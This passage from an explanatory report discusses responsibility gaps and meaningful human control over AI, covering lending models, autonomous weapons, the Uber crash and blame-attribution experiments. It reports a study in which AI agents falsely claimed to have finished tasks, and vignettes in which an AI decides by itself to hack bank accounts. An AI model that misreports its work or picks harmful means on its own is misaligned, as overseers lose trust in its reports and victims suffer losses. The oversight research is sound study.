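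| Position | Premise denied | Is AI distinctive? |
|---|---|---|
| Himmelreich, Johnson and Köhler: people are responsible for choosing to use a risky system | Makers and users lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires | No, although Köhler sets stricter duties for AI than for animals |
| Königs: the gap is a mirage | Autonomous systems cause harm without recklessness or malice by developers or users | No |
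| Kiener: there is an abundance of responsibility | Nobody is responsible for a harm they could not foresee or prevent | In degree, because so many people contribute |
| Llorca Albareda: the gap reduces to many hands or collective agency | AI's own agency creates a new problem of responsibility | Mostly no, although some aspects are specific to AI |
| Vallor and Vierkant: the real gap is one of vulnerability | Missing knowledge and control are what set AI apart | In degree, because AI widens a gap that institutions already had |
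| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks: the real problem is control gaps | Blame can be fitting when it is impossible to blame anyone | No, since people and organisations have control gaps too |
| Tigard: existing practices can cope | New technology leaves people without ways to hold anyone responsible | No |
| Danaher: some gaps are welcome | None, but he denies that a gap is always bad | Yes, because people can delegate tragic choices to machines that feel no anguish |

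## Meaningful human control

A bank that worries about responsibility gaps could have a loan officer approve every refusal its model recommends, but the officer would add little beyond formal approval if they could not tell which refusals were wrong. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced the same problem when governments promised to keep people in charge, and they began to ask for "meaningful human control". In the wider debate, the phrase now means the kind of control people need over an automated system to be responsible for what it does.

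### From weapons to cars and hospitals

Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into wide use in 2013. The UK government had promised that people would always control its weapons, but its Ministry of Defence had written that an unmanned aircraft could legally attack targets using only its own sensors, provided it properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. Article 36's *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) argued that the government had to explain what it meant by control, since someone sets limits on the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon.

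Article 36 wanted human control over each attack. The people responsible would need enough information about the target area, why the system had proposed a target, and the attack's likely effects. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

A memo to diplomats later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), gives an example of inadequate control in which someone presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. It also discusses weapons that armies already had, such as "sensor-fused" shells. A commander fires one over a chosen area, and it strikes the first object whose heat matches a target profile, such as the engine of an armoured vehicle. A school bus might match too. The commander does not pick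 the target but can know what else is in the area if it is small and the search is short. Limits on place and time can therefore make up for some of the control people give up when a machine chooses the target.

Many governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban on autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, explain that it left room for some autonomy in weapons, was easy to understand, and didn't require diplomats to define autonomy. But its vagueness was also a problem. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out that people were dropping Article 36's words "over individual attacks". Those words matter because a general who sends out a weapon for a week may control the weapon in some sense without controlling any of its attacks.

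Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, medical robots and software that advises on decisions. People have much more control over some of these than others. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that surgical robots usually copy a surgeon's hand movements, so the surgeon remains in direct control, whereas the most automated cars need no driver. Calvert also reports a common complaint that engineers can't get clear instructions from the phrase "meaningful human control".

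### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential attempt to define the phrase. It starts from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which requires an action to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper treats the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so both requirements apply to the people and the machine together.

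The first half becomes a condition called tracking. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour changes with the relevant moral reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory that knowledge requires more than true belief. Suppose someone watching a Wimbledon final leaves the room and comes back to see Federer win. Rain has stopped play, and the television is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match too, so the viewer's belief that he won it is true, but the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

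A machine can also be right by accident. One program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the test pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To find out whether a system tracks something, engineers therefore have to ask what it would do in other circumstances. No system responds correctly every time, so somebody also has to decide how reliable it must be.

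Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the second half of guidance control, that the mechanism is the person's own, into a condition they call tracing. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own partly by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin, for example, cannot blame the coin for the result. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses a system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for it.

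Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action just before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control of an autonomous weapon even if nobody approves the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can have control without approving the attack, but they doubt that following procedures is enough. The commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law on that battlefield, whether the enemy could take over its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. A commander who follows the procedures but lacks the right training may be unable to judge these things.

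Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable.

### The lending model under both conditions

Suppose the bank's policy is to ignore a missed payment caused by its own failed transfer. An applicant with a steady job and no high debts who missed a payment for this reason gets 40 points on the scorecard described earlier, instead of 70, and the bank refuses the loan. An otherwise identical applicant who forgot to pay also gets 40. The score is the same whether or not the missed payment gives the bank a reason to refuse, so the scorecard fails the tracking condition.

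The small neural network gives the same applicants the same scores, so it fails in the same way. A readable system can still fail to track the right reasons, although the failure is easier to find.

This version of the case can still pass the tracing condition, even though the applicant gets the wrong answer. The head of credit can be blamed because they have the scorecard's documentation, could easily learn that the scorecard ignores the causes of missed payments, and know that refused applicants may hold them responsible.

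Now suppose the bank corrects the problem by recording "no" for any missed payment that the bank itself caused. Tests show that the model now follows the bank's policy closely in normal conditions. The vendor's engineers know that it becomes unreliable in a recession, but they regard lending decisions as the bank's business. The bank's managers know that they must answer for refusals, but the vendor has not told them about this weakness, and they have no way to discover it. The model tracks the right reasons for now, but it fails the tracing condition because nobody both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same division between a weapon's programmers and its commanders, and call it a responsibility gap. The gap matters before any harm occurs, because nobody is preparing to withdraw the model when a recession starts.

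*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to score tracing for automated cars. Assessors rate each person on a six-point scale for operating the system, being involved in it, understanding it, and being aware of their moral responsibility for it. They take the highest rating anyone gets on each aspect, and the lowest of those four is the final score.

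At the bank, an engineer might get 6 for understanding and 1 for moral awareness, while a manager gets 1 for understanding and 6 for moral awareness. If somebody also gets 6 on each of the other two aspects, the bank scores a perfect 6 under the model, although no single person meets the tracing condition. A better method would take the lower of each person's ratings for understanding and moral awareness, then use the highest result, which would give the bank a score of 1.

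### Whose reasons count

Suppose the head of credit did know that the original scorecard ignored the bank's errors, and kept using it because checking for them would cost money. The scorecard would then respond well to the wish to save money but badly to the duty to treat applicants fairly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that they also don't say what kind of reasons they mean.

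A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, often described as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Several researchers who applied the tracking condition to cars and smart homes had understood reasons as people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

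Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. People with an irresistible addiction act on their own beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop. Guidance control must therefore concern normative reasons. The lending case supports him. If managers wrongly believe that people from a certain town are bad risks, a model that turns those people away follows the managers' motivating reasons perfectly, but the bank should still get rid of it.

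This correction leads to another problem, because some normative reasons are the same for everyone. If refusing an application would harm the applicant for no benefit, an officer, an engineer and a regulator would all have the same reason not to refuse it. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral, and classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are like this. Some supporters of the theory had used tracking to work out who was responsible, but finding that a model responds to an agent-neutral reason does not show who controls the model.

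Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters could deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which would make their theory incompatible with utilitarianism. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of theories like Fischer's. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge whether the system behaves as it should. He prefers the last option, and it handles the commander's unlawful attack well. The weapon fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to strong reasons not to attack, but the commander is still responsible under the tracing condition.

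### Why a person in the loop may have no control

Engineers call a person "in the loop" if a system needs that person's approval to act. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such a person may be badly placed to help. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also tend to leave people the tasks that were too hard to automate. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice operators get at running the plant by hand. They lose the skill to do so, but still have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

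People are also poor at watching for rare events. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who urged manufacturers not to make monitoring an automated car one of the driver's main tasks. The examiners did not think ordinary driver training could prepare people for that task.

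Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the machine has raised no alarm. It is often a sensible habit, though it can look like laziness. If a model is right 99 times out of 100, an officer who checks every file carefully will nearly always find the effort unnecessary.

An overseer may also lack time or information. Abbink and colleagues mention a drone pilot who has only a moment to decide whether to strike and must rely heavily on the system's recommendation. The loan officer may have plenty of time but see only a score. Giving either of them what the other lacks would not help.

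### Whether overseers catch errors

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82 per cent of the images when the suggestion was right, but for only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

Training may not solve the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. This group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, even though they knew that language models make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.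 The sample was small.

People may defer to human experts in the same way. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. If a bank replaced its model with a consultant, its officers might therefore approve the consultant's mistakes too.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. This suggests that overseers help most when they have information the AI lacks. For example, a loan officer may help if they have met the applicant, but probably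 won't if they see only the model's inputs.

An overseer can also increase the number of errors. Suppose, as before, that the bank's model gets 1,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong. An officer reviews all of them and catches a quarter of the errors, but also reverses 2 per cent of the 99,000 correct decisions. The officer removes 250 errors and adds 1,980, so the total rises from 1,000 to 2,730. An officer who catches a quarter of the errors reduces the total only by reversing fewer than about one in 400 correct decisions.

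The bank could test whether its officers catch errors by planting files with known errors among those they review and counting how many they catch. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays they see. If the officers catch hardly any of the errors, the bank cannot honestly cite their approval as evidence of control.

### Blaming the nearest person

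When an overseer misses an error in an automated system, people may blame the overseer alone, even if the overseer had limited control. This protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The best-known example is the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

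The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, because Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but engineers had programmed a one-second delay to prevent unnecessary braking, so the alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

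According to the NTSB, Vasquez was looking at a phone for much of the trip and would probably have had time to react if watching the road. The board named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying a television programme was only playing in the background while Vasquez checked work messages. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

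The case only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez could have watched the road and can be blamed in the ordinary way for looking at a phone instead. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people tend to do badly, and had removed the second operator and disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated for a lapse. Vasquez's fault does not reduce Uber's, just as an assassin is not excused because someone else also shot the victim. Even so, only Vasquez was prosecuted.

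### Overseeing AI agents

Checking each action is even less practical with AI agents. If the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence deals with 40 items an hour for eight hours, spending 30 seconds checking each one would take the leader two hours and 40 minutes a day. Checking one item in twenty would take eight minutes, but would miss any particular mistake 95 per cent of the time.

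Baum and colleagues propose concentrating oversight before and after the agent acts. The research leader first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must ask. It might require that unpublished work stay within the group, that students take priority over journalists, and that the agent ask before turning down the same student a second time. Afterwards the leader looks through the record for patterns and revises the agenda. Some checks still take place while the agent is working, but the leader decides in advance what triggers them.

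This applies the tracking condition to reasons that can't be identified from any single action. Baum and colleagues borrow a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, and distal reasons, such as long-term plans and commitments. In the case of the student who lost contact with their supervisor, the agent responded to proximal reasons, such as a full calendar, but not to the leader's distal commitment to supervising students.

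The proposal also includes an answer to Veluwenkamp. This leader has a particular duty to these students as their supervisor, even if everyone has some reason to want students to get good supervision. When an agent tracks reasons that come with a role, it is clear whose reasons they are. Baum and colleagues accept that this works only where someone has such a role, and they leave aside cases where several people share oversight. The lending case is one of these, since the managers, the vendor and the regulator have different duties.

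If the agent causes harm, the agenda helps to show who must answer for it. The leader is at fault if they wrote a careless agenda or never read the record. If the agenda was sound but the software did not follow it, the provider must answer. If everyone did their job and harm occurred anyway, the leader still owes the people affected an explanation. Baum and colleagues take this duty from Kiener's account of answerability.

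Baum and colleagues recognise that this paperwork could create an illusion of control, with agendas that nobody uses and inspections that nobody takes seriously. They cite a study in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. An inspection based on an agent's own reports would miss this, so the leader needs independent records, such as the mail server's log. Baum and colleagues report no trial of their method, and say that people should put off using agents in high-risk work if the technology cannot yet support it.

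### What governments have promised

Thirteen years after Article 36's paper, governments have not agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support.

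The United States and China made separate statements after Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of an agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Even if the leaders agreed to this, requiring people to be "involved" is a weak safeguard, because the person who presses the button in Article 36's example is involved in every attack.

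The European Union has gone further, with a binding law for civilian uses. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act counts the scoring of individual borrowers as high-risk, so these rules will cover the bank's model.

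The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Baum and colleagues argue that the kind of agenda they propose could satisfy Article 14 for AI agents. They add that the article ties oversight to a system's risk, autonomy and context, so whether an arrangement is good enough depends on the case. The doctors in Qazi's experiment had taken a course on AI and still did worse when the model's advice was wrong. This suggests that regulators should require a bank to show how many errors its overseers catch, as well as what training they have had.

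### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The case may involve both a human decision-maker and AI, though AI's role is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the software company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war.

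Investigators have not publicly established why the strike hit a school. Press reports, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The role of Anthropic's Claude, which Maven reportedly used at the time, is even less clear. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei had said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Both statements could be true whether a person approved a target that the software had wrongly recommended or the software had nothing to do with the mistake.

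A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One person approving them all would have been close to the button-presser Article 36 describes. But 50 people working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, so the total does not show that anyone lacked time.

An investigation would have to find out what the person who approved the strike could see, how old the information was, and who received any warnings. An officer who knew that the building was a school and approved the strike anyway would be culpable. If the screen showed only coordinates and the label of a military site, blaming the officer alone would make them a moral crumple zone. Investigators would then need to ask who knew that the intelligence was out of date and let others rely on it.

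## Whom people blame when AI causes harm

After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, some people in Arizona took out their anger on other self-driving cars, attacking them and harassing passengers who had nothing to do with the crash (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*).

Psychologists use "attribution of responsibility" to mean any judgement that someone is responsible, justified or not. To study these judgements, they usually write a short story, or vignette, in which AI contributes to some harm. Randomly assigned groups read different versions and rate how much blame each character deserves. If the versions differ in only one detail, that detail probably explains any large difference in blame.

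### When the AI chooses how to reach a goal

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story. In every version, a widely used AI system talks with a user called Henry Brown, then hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. In the first, Brown orders the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides that hacking is the best way. In the third, he just mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself to seek money and influence and hacks the bank to get them.

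Participants rated Brown's blame and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both as much as they liked. When Brown ordered the hack, his average score was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the AI chose the hack, Brown's average fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The scores barely changed when the AI also chose the goal, at 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI.

Carro and Lagnado attribute the change to autonomy, since people blamed whichever party had freely decided to commit the crime. This explains the AI's scores well, because the AI carried out the same hack in every version, but it is less convincing for Brown's. He is a criminal when he orders the hack and fairly innocent when he only asks for money, so his blame would probably have fallen even with a human assistant. It is odder that he still scored 49 when he had asked for nothing. Participants may have felt that people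 should answer for the tools they use, or they may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

Participants also saw Brown as more of a cause of the losses than the AI when he ordered the hack, even though the AI broke into the accounts. By contrast, a 2024 study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues used a story in which one person instigated a harm and another carried it out, and participants generally saw the person who carried it out as the actual cause. People seem to treat an AI that follows orders more like an instrument than an accomplice.

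### Swapping the roles

To compare people with AI more directly, Carro and Lagnado gave another 160 participants stories in which the AI gives the instructions and a person does the hacking. The table shows the average blame in these stories and in the matching original ones.

| Story | Blame for the one who gives instructions | Blame for the one who hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 (person) | 47 (AI) |
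| AI orders the hack, person carries it out | 57 (AI) | 87 (person) |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 (person) | 74 (AI) |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 26 (AI) | 94 (person) |

In every role, a person got more blame than an AI that did the same thing. A person who hacked the bank on an AI's orders got 40 points more blame than an AI that did so on a person's orders, but the difference was only 20 points when the hacker decided alone. This fits the idea that people partly excuse an AI that follows orders because they assume that it, unlike a person, could not refuse.

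The original and swapped stories came from separate studies, and readers of the swapped ones were about seven years older on average, so the comparison was not properly randomised. The differences are probably too large for age to explain.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI. In one version, a user orders the hack, and the developer had discovered in testing that its system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants thought this developer caused the losses about as much as the criminal user did. In another version, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer had skipped the safety tests. Participants thought this developer caused the losses about as much as the AI did.

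Mentioning the developer also lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. The user got less blame even when they had left the AI running unsupervised. Participants apparently felt that the humans had to divide the blame among themselves, although the separate scales did not require this. This view benefits anyone who can blame a careless supplier, but Kiener would call it a mistake, since he thinks one person's responsibility does not reduce another's.

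### When a person and an AI work as a team

People may blame a loan officer more for a mistake if the officer works with an AI system rather than a human colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues tested this in four studies with 1,801 people (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, 2026). Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team, made up of either two humans or a human and an AI. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 (the human they were judging had none of it) to 100 (that human had all of it).

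| Participants | Mistake | Human judged | Responsibility when paired with a human | Responsibility when paired with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discrimination | Participant | 41 | 48 |
| 602 | Falsified finances | An employee | 51 | 65 |
| 602 (same study) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 54 | 65 |
| 296 | Unaffordable loans | Participant | 48 | 59 |
| 601 | Discrimination | Participant | 45 | 56 |
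| 601 (same study) | Discrimination | An employee | 55 | 64 |

Participants always assigned more responsibility to a human paired with an AI than to a human paired with another human, even when they were judging themselves and had reason to blame the AI. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI as having less autonomy than a human colleague. In the study with 602 participants, they asked participants to rate each team member's autonomy. Pairing an employee with AI raised the employee's responsibility by about 12 points overall, and a statistical model linked 5 of those points to perceived autonomy, leaving more than half the effect to some other cause. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the employee as autonomous because they had just blamed the employee.

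Nyilasy and colleagues found evidence against two other explanations. Participants who imagined working with AI did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They also thought AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but how much of a mind they saw in it did not predict how they divided responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister any of the four studies, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Without preregistration, researchers have more freedom to choose the analysis that gives the result they hoped for, even unintentionally. Chance could fairly easily produce the result of the first study, but it is much less likely to produce a difference in the same direction in all six comparisons.

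### How both findings can be true

In the hacking story, people blamed the AI more than its user once the AI had chosen the crime, whereas working with AI made a lending employee seem more responsible. These findings are compatible, partly because participants in the two studies had different information. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did not know who had made the mistake, and many seem to have assumed that the human had the final say.

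The studies also make different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared a user's blame with an AI's, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who work with an AI to people who work with a colleague. The first study by Nyilasy and colleagues shows that a person can take more of the blame when paired with an AI than with a colleague, even if the AI gets most of it. Participants paired with an AI took 48 points of responsibility and left 52 for the AI, while those paired with a colleague took 41.

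If this explanation is right, people should blame an employee less when they know the employee had little say. Liu and Li (2026) found this pattern in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*. Their 300 participants read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, AI only searched and organised documents for a human reviewer. In another, AI wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and reject. In the version where AI was most involved, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

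On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewer's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 when AI only handled documents to 4.4 when it wrote the recommendation and 3.9 when it did most of the analysis. The AI's rating rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then 4.8. People therefore don't automatically turn an overseer into a moral crumple zone when they know how little the overseer could do.

The versions differed in several ways at once, including what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had, and how easily the reviewer could intervene, so the experiment does not show which of these matters. Liu and Li also kept poor records, so they cannot establish why the final sample leaves out 18 of the 318 people they recruited, or whether those 18 had already read a story.

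A loan officer might still worry about these results, because an angry applicant rarely knows who decided what. The bank could protect the officer by recording whether the model's advice was binding and whether anyone had the authority to override it, and Nyilasy and colleagues recommend something similar. But a bank that wanted the officer to take the blame would have a reason not to keep such records.

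### Whether an explanation changes who gets the blame

None of the experiments described so far varied how much anyone could find out about the AI's reasons. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) did, in three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, an AI system rejects a woman for a job as a software developer. Some participants read that the system gave no explanation. Others read that it rejected her either because she lacked experience or because she is a woman.

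With the explanation about experience, participants blamed the AI, its developer and the company that used it about as much as before, although they agreed that this system explained itself better than the one that gave no explanation. The sexist explanation led them to put more blame on the developer and the company, but not on the AI.

The other two studies moved the story to a hospital, where an AI system decides that Taylor's case is not urgent. Some participants read that Taylor eventually saw a doctor and got medication, while others read that Taylor died waiting. Those who read about the death blamed the hospital much more, and the developer and the AI somewhat more. When Lima and colleagues combined all three studies, a harmless explanation still did not change how much participants blamed anyone. Discriminatory explanations mainly increased blame for the developer.

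Some supporters of explainable AI hope that explanations will make it easier to hold people responsible. These results suggest that people react to what an explanation reveals, not to whether the system gives one. But participants already knew who had built the system, who had used it and what had gone wrong, and an explanation is more useful when those facts are in dispute. If an explanation showed that the bank's model had marked down an applicant because of a payment the bank itself had lost, investigators would know where to look. An experiment that gives participants a single sentence of explanation can't test that use.

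Lima and colleagues also tried to separate opacity from autonomy. In their last study, they told some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. Matthias based his argument on this feature of learning machines, but telling participants about it hardly changed how much control they thought the developer had. The attempt to vary autonomy therefore failed, so the study cannot show how opacity and autonomy work together.

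People's general views about machines mattered far more than the details of the story. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written reasons for how much they blamed the AI. Some wrote that the AI had made the decision, some that it only did what its programmers told it to, and some that nobody can blame software. The details of the story alone accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in blame for the AI, and adding these reasons raised the figure to about 44 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because participants gave their reasons after assigning blame, and a reason such as "the system is to blame" mostly restates the judgement it is supposed to explain.

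### Names, hobbies and the word "agent"

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in the first round of Covid vaccinations, though it included some administrators and people who worked from home. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts how the hospital's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms" and protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". MIT Technology Review later reported that the algorithm was a fairly simple set of rules that people had written, using facts such as an employee's age and job. The hospital had blamed an algorithm for its own policy, and the doctors directed some of their anger at the algorithm.

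Joo tested whether people blame AI more if they think it has a mind. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, giving programmers an average of 40 per cent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8. People who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

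That was only a correlation, so in the second study Joo varied the description of the AI. Some participants read about a vaccine system called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog, enjoys hiking and has Star Wars as his favourite film. Others read about a nameless program that did the same job. A second story, about censored news, used the same contrast. The personal details raised the AI's average fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not reduce the fault assigned to anyone else, and participants still rated the programmers and the company at around 6.

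In the third study, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the blame, this time for an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Giving the AI a name, a guitar and the ability to make intentional decisions raised its share from 6 to 10 per cent. The company's share fell from 29 to 23 per cent, but because the shares had to add up to 100, any increase in the AI's share had to lower someone else's. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and make it easier to reach statistical significance. There is therefore good evidence that people blame a human-like AI a little more, but only weak evidence that a company can escape blame by giving its AI a personality.

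The way an AI system is described also affects who gets credit for work made with it. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, and people disagreed about who deserved credit for it. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described an AI system to some participants as a tool used by an artist and to others as an agent that created the work. The agent description led participants to see the AI as more human-like and to give the artist a smaller share of the credit relative to the other people involved.

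The technical description of an AI can also affect how much people blame its user. Carro and Lagnado told a further 160 participants the hacking story but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack the bank, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 when a single AI did everything, although the user had typed the same request in both stories. Participants seem to have spread the responsibility over more parties. These were again separate groups of participants, and people may be less likely to overlook the user of a real system than Henry Brown. Still, the amount of technical detail that journalists and expert witnesses give may change how people judge the user.

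### Delegating to a machine to escape punishment

Participants in vignette studies lose nothing by blaming anyone, so Feier and colleagues used real money in a laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or to delegate. Some could delegate to a fellow participant, and others to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to four euros.

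After a success, delegating made no difference to the decision-maker's reward. After a failure, people who had delegated to an algorithm received an average reward of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people in the same group who had relied on their own answers. People who had delegated to another human were rewarded no better than those who had used their own answers. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to humans.

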